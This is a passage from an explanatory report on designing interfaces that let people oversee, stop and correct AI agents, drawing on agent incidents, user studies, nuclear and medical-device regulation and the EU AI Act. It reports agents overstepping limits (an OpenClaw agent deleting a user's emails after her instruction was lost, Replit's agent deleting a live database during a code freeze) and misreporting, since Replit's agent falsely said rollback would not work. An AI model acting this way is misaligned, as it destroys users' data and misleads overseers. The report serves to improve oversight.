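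The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the system replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to stay within the limit on how much text the model can process. If the summary left out her instruction, the model no longer had it when choosing its next action. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from Yue herself, as does the rest of the story, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real.

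Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. In Lee and See's terms, her trust was not specific enough. She had good evidence about how the agent handled a small inbox, but little about a large one.

Yue typed "do not do that" on her phone, then several other requests to stop. PC Gamer reports that she never sent the word "stop" by itself, which another user said would have ended whatever the agent was doing. Someone watching their emails disappear is unlikely to remember the exact wording of a command. A stop button on the phone would have avoided the problem. The screen could also have listed the instructions still in force, and Yue might then have noticed that hers was missing.

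However, no stop button could have prevented the first deletions. Yue's rule existed only as text in a conversation, so it worked only if the model still had that text and followed it. It would have been safer to give the agent permission to read emails but not delete them. The mail service would then have refused a request to delete, even if the agent had lost the instruction. An interface can make such a permission easy to set, but the mail service or the software that connects the agent to it has to enforce it.

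### Messages and hard stops

To someone typing in a chat box, a request that an agent stop can look the same as a command that stops it. The request is more text for the model, so it has no effect until the model reads it, and then only if the model follows it. The command, a hard stop, ends the work from outside the model, whether or not the model would have followed the request.

According to *Steering queue* in OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary message does not interrupt an action already running. Suppose an agent has requested five deletions of 100 emails each, and the user objects during the second. If the deletions run one after another, OpenClaw finishes the second and skips the other three, so the user loses 200 emails. If all five started together, they all finish before the objection reaches the model, and the user loses 500. In both cases, the model then chooses the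 next step and could still request more deletions.

OpenClaw's control screen has a "Send now" link that interrupts running actions when this is safe. Otherwise, the screen shows "Steering…", with an explanation of the wait when the user points at the label. The user can at least see that the message has not yet taken effect. Someone writing to the agent from a messaging app may not see these labels, and the product may have worked differently when Yue used it.

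The documentation warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped. The stop command travels separately from ordinary messages and reports what happened. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a similar separation in its coding product. A queued message waits until the agent has finished its current work, "Steer now" sends it to the agent during that work, and Stop interrupts the agent. If a user left the message "leave the database alone" in the queue, the agent could change the database before receiving it.

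A system could treat any message containing the word "stop" as a hard stop, but then "stop looking at resellers" would end the whole task. This is another trade-off between misses and false alarms. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed one can lead to the loss of an inbox, so it would often be sensible to pause on an ambiguous message and ask the user what they meant.

#### What a stop has to reach

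If a system stops only an agent's current work while messages are waiting, the next message may restart the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the product therefore cancels the waiting messages first and then the active work, to avoid a "half-stopped session". OpenClaw also does not resume stopped work after a restart.

An agent may also have started a command that runs in the background. In OpenClaw, using "Send now" while the agent is waiting for such a command ends the wait but leaves the command running. The model receives instructions for stopping it. A screen that shows the agent has stopped should also list anything still running, so that the user knows about it too.

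Stopping at once is not always the safest choice. An agent that is renaming a function in 40 files will leave a broken program if it stops after 20. Databases handle this problem with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. An agent's interface could let the user choose between stopping immediately and stopping at the next safe point. In Yue's case, an immediate stop was better because every further deletion made things worse.

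When several people share an agent, designers also have to decide whose corrections it should follow. By default, OpenClaw lets one person in a conversation redirect work that another started. This is useful if a colleague spots a problem first. But the work continues with the permissions of the person who started it, so the colleague can influence actions they could not carry out themselves.

### The deleted database

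The other well-known incident was mainly a failure of recovery. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

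The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, and he believed it. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

A better interface could have corrected that belief by listing the available restore points, with the time of each and whether it included the database, using information from the storage system instead of text from the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim by an agent, but users would not need to be so sceptical if they had a list of restore points.

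The agent had the technical ability to change the database, and the freeze apparently did not remove that ability, so a better screen would not have saved the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from those used by live products. This separation addresses the cause more directly than a warning would. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risk to their code. The planning mode will be safe only if the agent cannot change anything while it is on. If the mode merely instructs the agent not to make changes, it has the same weakness as Yue's request.

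#### Restoring an earlier state

A system can restore an earlier state only if it saved a copy before the damage, the copy includes what the agent changed, and the agent can't delete it. The Replit case illustrates the risk, as does one from a few days later that Vanlightly describes in *Remediation*, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files.

Restoring an earlier version can also remove good work. According to the documentation quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback discarded everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. Suppose the system saves a project at 10:00, the user writes a new page at 10:20 and the agent deletes a table at 10:40. Going back to 10:00 recovers the table but loses the page. Before the user confirms, an interface should show what they would lose and ideally let them restore only the table.

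The rollback also covered the agent's conversation. If a system restores the database but not the conversation, the agent may continue as if the table were still missing. If it restores both, the agent has no record of its mistake and may repeat it, so the user might need to add an instruction about the table.

Restoring a project does not undo an email or payment that an agent has already sent. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. Anthropic used its model Claude to make these judgements, and Claude had incomplete information about the systems involved. A deletion that looks reversible, for example, may be permanent if nobody made a backup. But if irreversible actions are about as rare as this estimate suggests, an interface could require approval for them without interrupting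 people often.

### Interruptions by experienced users

The same Anthropic study examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

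Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The company sees the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving everything it does. The Decoder was less impressed, and reported the same figures under a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

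Like an approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors people caught. Users made about 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, only about three in 100 of their turns would include an interruption to correct or inform the agent.

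Some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals of approval prompts. A user who sees five prompts in a turn (an invented number) and refuses 3% of them (the rate Anthropic later reported for all users) would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. If that user turned the prompts off and their interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, they would be intervening less often overall. The study does not combine refusals and interruptions into one measure.

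Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. If those tasks make turns longer, users have more time to interrupt each one. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as beginners', interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than beginners make by interrupting 5% of theirs.

The people with 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. They must have averaged about five sessions a day, because the comparison included only users who joined after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The study compares users with different amounts of experience, which is weaker evidence of learning than following the same people over time.

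People may also intervene less because the agent has improved and needs less correction. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So a change in the number of interventions doesn't by itself show whether people are supervising more or less closely, because it also depends on how often the agent goes wrong.

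The figures show that many experienced users depend on being able to step in while the agent works, so it matters more that they can do so quickly and reliably. A test with planted errors could show whether experienced users also supervise better than less experienced ones.

#### When the agent stops by itself

An agent can make correction easier by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

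When an agent asks a question and waits for the answer, the user doesn't have to notice a problem in time to stop it. But this helps only if the model recognises that it should ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In both the Replit and OpenClaw incidents, the agent carried on when it should have waited, so a user who relied on it to ask would have had no protection.

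### Looking away during short waits

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is enough time to check a message but makes starting other work awkward. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who regularly used agents. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's displayed reasoning hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven used their phone or social media.

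People have to keep checking on an agent even while doing something else, because it may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. One participant said of this, "your vigilance is everywhere."

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. In it, another AI model reads the agent's work as it happens, lists decisions the user never specified, such as the formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask questions there without disturbing the agent, because Sidecar cannot change the work or send the agent anything unless the user acts.

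In a test, 16 employees of a large technology company each did two 15-minute tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built simple web tools. The median waits were similar in both conditions, at 72 and 76 seconds.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
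| Median rating of involvement in the AI's work (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Median rating of mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions before the agent finished. One used it to see what kind of game the agent was building, decided they wanted something else and intervened. When working without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

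These reports suggest that a good display can help people correct an agent earlier, but the researchers did not measure a hit rate. Time on the agent's tab is also a poor measure of attention, since one participant stayed there while using their phone. The condition without Sidecar had no second chat, so people using Sidecar may have stayed more because the chat gave them something to do than because of the list of decisions. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

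Many participants said they looked at Sidecar more than at the code in the main chat. This may make them less likely to notice a bad decision that the second model overlooks. Sidecar's list of decisions also did not always match what the user wanted to know. One designer saw decisions about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had found a font.

Some of the higher mental demand came from thinking about the task, so the increase is not necessarily a fault. But participants also spent effort working out what the suggestions meant, and one described getting caught in a loop as new suggestions kept arriving. People might tolerate this for 15 minutes in a study but ignore the panel after a week at work.

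A side panel also works poorly for the longest runs. By early January 2026, one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display effectively for only half an hour. During runs that long, the system has to get the user's attention when it matters, for example by sending an alert to their phone before an irreversible action and waiting for a reply. The alert should include a button that stops the agent, so the user does not have to run to another machine.

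## How nuclear power, medical devices and EU law handle interface design

The makers of most AI agents decide for themselves how to design an approval prompt or a stop button, and whether to test it with users. Companies that build nuclear plants or medical devices have to satisfy a regulator about their interface design and user testing. Both industries have had serious accidents in which the interface misled people, though it was never the only cause.

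### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open for more than two hours. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam. The light on the panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. When the light went out, the operators assumed the valve had shut.

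The plant also had no instrument that showed the level of coolant in the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer. That level was high, so they thought the core had enough coolant and took steps that made the accident worse.

A better light could have prompted the operators to close a backup valve and end the leak, though it would not have unstuck the first valve. Other failures had little to do with the displays. Workers had mistakenly left valves in the emergency feedwater system closed after a test a few days earlier, but the control panel made this maintenance error harder to find. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, tags on the switches covered the lights that showed the valves were closed, and the operators took about eight minutes to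 notice. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures.

Like the green ticks in Magentic-UI, the relief-valve light did not depend on what it was supposed to show. New US licensing rules for reactors, known as Part 53, address this kind of fault by requiring a direct indication of equipment status that affects whether the equipment can perform its safety function.

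### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured.

When the machine detected a fault, it stopped in one of two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P to proceed with the same settings, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, as Leveson and Turner explain in *The Operator Interface*. The machine could pause as many as 40 times in a day, and operators had come to think that the pauses did not endanger patients. An operator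 had little reason to treat the next pause differently, just as a developer who has approved 30 harmless commands has little reason to treat the next command differently.

In an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine delivered an overdose and then displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen also wrongly showed that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. A clear and accurate message might have prevented the second burst of radiation, but not the first.

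The overdoses sometimes involved operator error, but according to an abstract of Leveson and Turner's paper, the main causes were software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practice. After the accidents, the manufacturer announced a separate hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse. This protected patients even if the software was wrong and the operator pressed P. It is a better remedy than a clearer error message because it doesn't depend on a person responding correctly. Denying an agent permission to delete emails is better than a stop button for the same reason.

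Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as when designers forget to consider a condition. Better coding would not prevent those accidents, so designers need a way to find missing requirements, which is one purpose of the analysis that regulators now expect.

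### The review model for nuclear plants

NRC staff use a document called NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors work of companies applying to build or run a nuclear plant. The NRC published the current edition, Revision 3, in November 2012. It has 12 elements. The last column of this table applies each one to a relief valve that may stick open. (These examples are illustrations and do not come from the document.)

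| Element | What the applicant has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programme management | A qualified team has a plan, and the authority to carry it out | The team can insist on changing a misleading light |
| Operating experience review | The team has studied problems in similar earlier designs | It knows about earlier valves that stuck |
| Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | The design assigns each safety function to people, automation or both | Either an operator or the control system closes the backup valve |
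| Task analysis | The team has identified people's tasks and the information and controls they need | Operators need the valve's real position and the coolant level |
| Staffing and qualifications | There are enough people with the right qualifications | Someone is free to diagnose a leak while others handle alarms |
| Treatment of important human actions | The team has identified the actions that matter most to safety and how people might get them wrong | Closing the backup valve is one of these actions |
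| Interface design | Alarms, displays and controls meet the needs found earlier | A sensor on the valve drives the light |
| Procedure development | Instructions are accurate and easy to use | Operators have steps for a suspected leak |
| Training | Staff learn the knowledge and skills the tasks require | Crews practise with instruments that disagree |
| Verification and validation | The design has what people need, and people can run the plant safely with it | A crew deals with a stuck valve in a simulator |
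| Design implementation | The finished plant matches the tested design | An inspector checks the wiring of the light |
| Human performance monitoring | Safety does not decline over time | The operator checks that crews still detect the fault years later |

The company designs the screens only after it has worked out what people will have to do. This task analysis determines what the plant has to measure, so designers don't start from whatever data are already available. At Three Mile Island, such an analysis might have shown that operators needed to know the coolant level in the core, which no instrument measured.

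*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) describes three separate evaluations under verification and validation. The first checks that the interface contains everything the task analysis called for. The second checks the interface against guidelines on human abilities and limits, which cover, for example, whether people can read it. The third is a set of performance tests in which people use the hardware and software together. A control room could pass the first two and fail the third if, for instance, every alarm was present and legible but 50 sounded at once.

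The company applying for the licence is responsible for this work, and NRC staff review both the process and the resulting design. They also check where the human-factors team sits in the organisation and whether it has enough authority that engineers can't ignore its advice.

The 12 elements do not suit every reactor. According to the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026), the agency wrote NUREG-0711 for large light-water reactors, the kind in the present US fleet. Some new designs may run with almost no human intervention, have no conventional control room, or let staff monitor several reactors remotely. A full review of a small, simple reactor could require more work than the reactor's risks justify and still miss its new features.

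The NRC draws up a separate review plan for each application. Its staff first describe how the plant will operate and what people will do there. They then select the features that matter most to safety or are most likely to cause people difficulty, choose which of the applicant's human-factors activities to review, and decide which standards to apply. The plan still draws on the elements of NUREG-0711, but the depth of the review depends on the design.

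### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar guidance for devices such as infusion pumps and blood glucose meters. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) covers everything a person interacts with when using the device, including the packaging and instructions. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

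The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, which lists each task a user performs, how the user might get it wrong, what harm could follow and what the manufacturer has done about it. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. The FDA considers the severity of the harm more useful than its probability for deciding which errors to address, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. Many such errors surprise the designers when they first watch people use the device.

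The FDA ranks the ways a manufacturer can address a hazard. Preferably, the manufacturer should remove it through design, for example by shaping a connector so that it does not fit the wrong part. If that is impossible or impractical, the manufacturer can add protection such as an interlock or an alert. Training and warnings in the manual come last, because people have to remember them. For an email agent, withholding permission to delete would belong in the first group, a prompt before each deletion in the second, and advice to watch the agent carefully in the third. Many AI products rely heavily on the second and third.

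#### Formative and validation tests

Manufacturers run formative tests with users while developing a device, to find problems and change the design. They can use a rough mock-up, ask participants to think aloud and even recruit their own employees, although the FDA warns that employees may know the device too well. Once the design is finished, manufacturers run a validation test to show that users can use the device safely. The participants must represent the real users and perform all the critical tasks in realistic conditions, without help or thinking aloud.

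The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three people testing an infusion pump start to purge the line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the purge options on the screen confused them. Two other participants who did not make the mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the error. If the manufacturer had skipped formative testing, its first validation test would in effect have become a formative test.

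The recommended minimum is 15 participants for each distinct group of users. A device for both nurses and patients would therefore need at least 30. The number comes partly from a study by Faulkner, published in 2003, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the results and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found:

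| People in the sample | Average share of problems found | Lowest share in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

These figures are percentages of the problems that Faulkner knew about, so a problem that none of the 60 people encountered would not count. They also come from a single piece of software. If each participant independently has a probability *p* of making a particular error, the chance that a test with *n* people reveals it at least once is

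1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In a test with 15 people, the chance that at least one of them makes a given error is about 96% if one user in five makes it, 54% if one in 20 does and 14% if one in 100 does. The FDA says users and problems vary too much for a formula to give the right sample size. It treats validation mainly as a way to find and explain problems, not to measure how often they occur.

Most of the agent-display experiments described earlier would not qualify as validation tests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 participants in each of their studies, and those in the second study thought aloud. These were reasonable ways to explore a design, but a company could not use them to show that its finished product was safe.

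#### The 2026 editions

The FDA issued a revised edition of the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, reports that the agency lists three changes: updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation and the removal of an appendix on how to structure a report. The list includes no change to the minimum sample. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, says in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency's expectations for validation have not fundamentally changed.

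In May, the FDA completed a second guidance document, on what manufacturers should send to the agency. FDA staff explained it in July at an event on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). If a change does not affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling, the manufacturer sends only a conclusion and a short summary. If the change affects one of these but the manufacturer can justify not running a new validation test, the manufacturer sends its reasons. Otherwise, it sends a full report with the test results. In every case, the manufacturer still has to do the human-factors work that its device requires.

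In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface unchanged, so a summary is enough. However, a change in the algorithm can alter how people use an identical screen. As an invented example, suppose the old version makes ten errors in 1,000 scans and doctors catch six of them. The new version makes four, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only one. Patients are better off because the number of uncaught errors falls from four to three, but the share of errors that doctors catch falls from 60% to 25%. A validation test of the old version would therefore overstate how much protection the doctors now provide.

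### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, to design and develop them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". This wording makes the interface part of development, although a company that added a review screen to a finished system could still comply if the screen worked.

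Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
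- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An agent might therefore have to complete or undo a half-finished change before it stops. A request typed in a chat box would probably not meet this requirement if the model could ignore it.

The duty on automation bias is harder to assess. A provider could tell users about the bias in a manual, the kind of remedy the FDA ranks weakest. Duolingo's new guidelines seem to have helped, but its supervisors still upheld 29% of the fabricated alerts. Since Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, a provider would have a stronger case if it could show that people using its interface catch errors.

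A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

#### What providers and deployers have to do

A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer that has bought software to rank job applicants. Article 14 allows for oversight measures that the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to put in place. Before the employer receives the software, the provider might add a button to override a ranking and specify in the instructions that a recruiter should read every rejected application.

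Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

A well-designed button will not help much if the employer gives the recruiter 20 seconds per application or disciplines recruiters who override the ranking. Article 26 would mainly apply to that failure. Article 14 would mainly apply when a competent recruiter has plenty of time but may have no way to see why the software rejected someone. In practice, the employer and the software provider could each blame the other unless they had agreed beforehand how long a proper review takes and tested it.

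The Act gives less detail than the FDA about how to show that oversight works. Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, including for compliance with Article 14, but does not specify a number of participants or a hit rate. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own compliance and does not need outside approval of the interface first, whereas a control room interface needs the NRC's approval.

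#### Dates and standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing them at the European Commission's request, and one draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still unfinished at the end of 2025, past the original deadline for the standards, and the Commission gave such delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, providers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until then, providers have to justify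 their own interpretation of "effectively".

### General-purpose AI

The nuclear and medical processes both begin with known tasks and users, such as a nurse operating an infusion pump. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't list everything people will ask for, and the users may include both a surgeon and a child.

The Act has the same difficulty, because whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose. A general assistant is not automatically high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to it. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. An employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants could become responsible for designing its oversight, even though it cannot change the model and may have little control over the interface.

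A maker that can't analyse every task can still analyse the actions that tasks share. An agent may book museum tickets one day and order laboratory supplies the next, but both involve a payment. The maker could treat approving a payment as a critical task and overlooking a wrong item or date as the use error. It could show the order beside the user's original request, then plant a wrong date in a test to see whether people notice. The NRC's recent approach to new reactors similarly concentrates on the human actions that matter most to safety.

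This works better for visible actions than for errors in advice or analysis. Users need no special knowledge to recognise that a payment is set for the wrong day, but whether they can catch a mistake in a legal summary depends on what they know about the law. A maker could test a few important groups separately, as the FDA recommends, but it would learn little about other users from testing lawyers. An organisation that adopts the assistant for a particular job is better placed to test it with its own staff.

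A validation test for AI would also need planted errors. If 15 people each reviewed ten outputs from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, they would see only about three errors in total. Planting two errors for each person would add 30 chances to catch one. If people caught 12 of those, the estimated hit rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify a display that hardly anyone can use, but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

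Monitoring after release matters more for AI than for most devices, because a company may replace the model several times a year while the screen stays the same. FDA staff said at their July event that one reason for not defining complexity is that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface. The last element of the NRC's model, checking that human performance does not decline, would be a useful addition to the process for an AI product. A company could repeat the test with planted errors after each major update, even if the screen had not changed.

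### Whether the processes reduce errors

The evidence that these processes reduce errors is mostly indirect. The FDA states that many manufacturers have found that with these processes they need fewer design changes and costly updates after a product goes on sale, but it gives no figures. O'Hara and colleagues write that regulators and the public have the greatest confidence in a control room that a qualified team has designed and tested in this way, but confidence is not a measure of how many errors operators make.

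Faulkner's results are better evidence for the step of finding problems, since they show that even a small group of users can reveal most of the known problems in a piece of software. Users' safety then depends on the designers fixing those problems without creating new ones, which is why the FDA recommends testing the changes again.

The accident record can't settle the question either. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry changed its training, procedures and equipment as well as its control rooms. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 corrected the software and added protective hardware. If accidents became rarer afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much the interface changes helped.

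AI companies can give two versions of a display to randomly chosen users, plant harmless errors in both, and count how many errors users catch with each. Reactor builders can't easily run a similar experiment with control rooms across a country's plants. An AI company could compare a display that went through task analysis and formative testing with one that did not, which would test that design process more directly than the nuclear and medical fields have been able to.

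## When interface decisions should be made

US regulators expect nuclear plant designers to work out the operators' tasks before designing the screens. Most makers of AI agents can work in any order. If they leave the interface until last, they may find that a control they want depends on a choice they made months earlier.

Take an invented online shop that is building an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent will read a customer's complaint, look up the order and pay the refund. A support manager will oversee it. She needs to see the reason for each refund, pause the agent, and reverse a payment that it should not have made. (The shop's figures below are also invented.)

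### From defining the task to updating the agent

The team begins by defining the task, which largely determines what the manager can reverse. The shop can't take money back once it has reached a customer's account, but it can cancel an approved refund that it hasn't sent yet. A "reverse" button therefore needs a delay between approval and payment. Suppose the agent approves ten wrong refunds an hour and the manager notices after 30 hours. Without a delay, the shop has already paid all 300. With a 24-hour delay, it has paid 60, and she can cancel the other 240. However, with the delay the shop can't promise customers their money within minutes. If it makes that promise at launch and adds the delay later, it has to break the promise as well as change the code.

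The team then collects data, including past refunds. The manager wants reasons such as "arrived broken, photo attached, bought 12 days ago". If the old records contain only an amount and the word "approved", the team can't use them to train the agent to give reasons or to check the reasons it gives. Staff could add reasons to old cases, but they would often be guessing why a colleague paid a refund two years ago.

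The team also asks people to rate the agent's draft decisions. Raters who see only the message to the customer may prefer the friendlier message, which will often grant the refund. To judge whether the refund is justified, they need the order and the shop's rules on the same screen. If the team notices this only after training, it has to pay for new ratings and train the model again.

Training can teach the model to give its reasons in a fixed form and to ask for help when the evidence is unclear. It can't guarantee that the model will pause when it should, as Summer Yue found when an agent deleted her emails, or that the reason the model gives is the one that led to the refund. A shop that rents its model from another company may be unable to retrain it. The shop can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon, but the model may not follow them reliably.

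For these reasons, much of what the manager needs has to come from the software around the model. In *Supporting Usability through Software Architecture*, Bass and John (2001) argued that developers have to build functions such as cancelling and undo into a system from the start, because these functions affect so much of its design. Even a cancel button, which takes up little of the screen, requires the program to save its state before it begins a command, so that it can return to that state if the user cancels.

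*Bringing Usability Concerns to the Design of Software Architecture* (John, Bass and colleagues, 2004) describes what else cancelling requires. The software must be able to receive the command at any time, since nobody can predict when a user will want to cancel. It should acknowledge the command within 150 milliseconds, or the user will try again. If the part of the program doing the work has stopped responding, something outside that part has to end the work.

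The part of the refund agent that sends payments would have to check for a pause before each payment and track which refunds are waiting and which have been sent. If the team adds a pause button that stops only the model, refunds already in the queue will still go out. The software also has to save the photo, the order date and the version of the rules that the agent used. The team can add this log later, but the manager will then have evidence only for refunds made after the change.

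By the time the team designs the screen, the screen can show only what the software has recorded. Within that limit, changes are fairly easy. Developers commonly keep the display separate from the rest of a program so that they can revise it after tests with users. For instance, the team could move the photo next to the stated reason without changing the payment system.

Defaults are even easier to change, but changing them can affect the overseer a lot. If the manager has to approve refunds above $50, she might get 20 approval prompts a day. Lowering the limit to $10 takes a minute and might raise that to 200. A default also depends on earlier work. Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code because it had already built the automated check.

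After release, the shop may replace the model, and the new one may make different mistakes. If the log records which model and instructions produced each refund, the team can compare the two versions and return to the old one if necessary. Without that record, the team would have trouble telling whether a rise in wrong refunds came from the new model, a change in the rules or a busy week before Christmas.

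### How rating screens shape the model

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common version, people compare two or more outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. The screen where people make these comparisons is therefore an interface for correcting the language model, although its effects appear only after training.

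Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment research often treats the screen where people rate responses as an implementation detail. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how this screen can affect training. Its raters ranked four to nine responses at a time instead of choosing between two. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. But comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, so the developers had to change their training method to keep the model from overfitting.

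#### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental rating screen designed to make long answers easier to compare. A language model splits each answer into single claims. The screen fades the claims that seem less relevant to the user's question and links similar claims in the two answers. In a test with 160 people, accuracy was 4.7% higher than with ordinary side-by-side text, and 6.4% higher when people were unsure of their choice. Each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average, which would add 50 hours of work to a set of 10,000 ratings.

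"Accuracy" here means agreement with the preferences in an existing public data set, whose contributors compared whole texts, the method that DxHF is supposed to improve on. If a rater used DxHF to find an error that those contributors had missed, the rater's answer would count as wrong. The gain may therefore be larger or smaller than the figures suggest. Shi and colleagues also say that the design does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, because it breaks the text into pieces.

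#### Changing what raters see or learn

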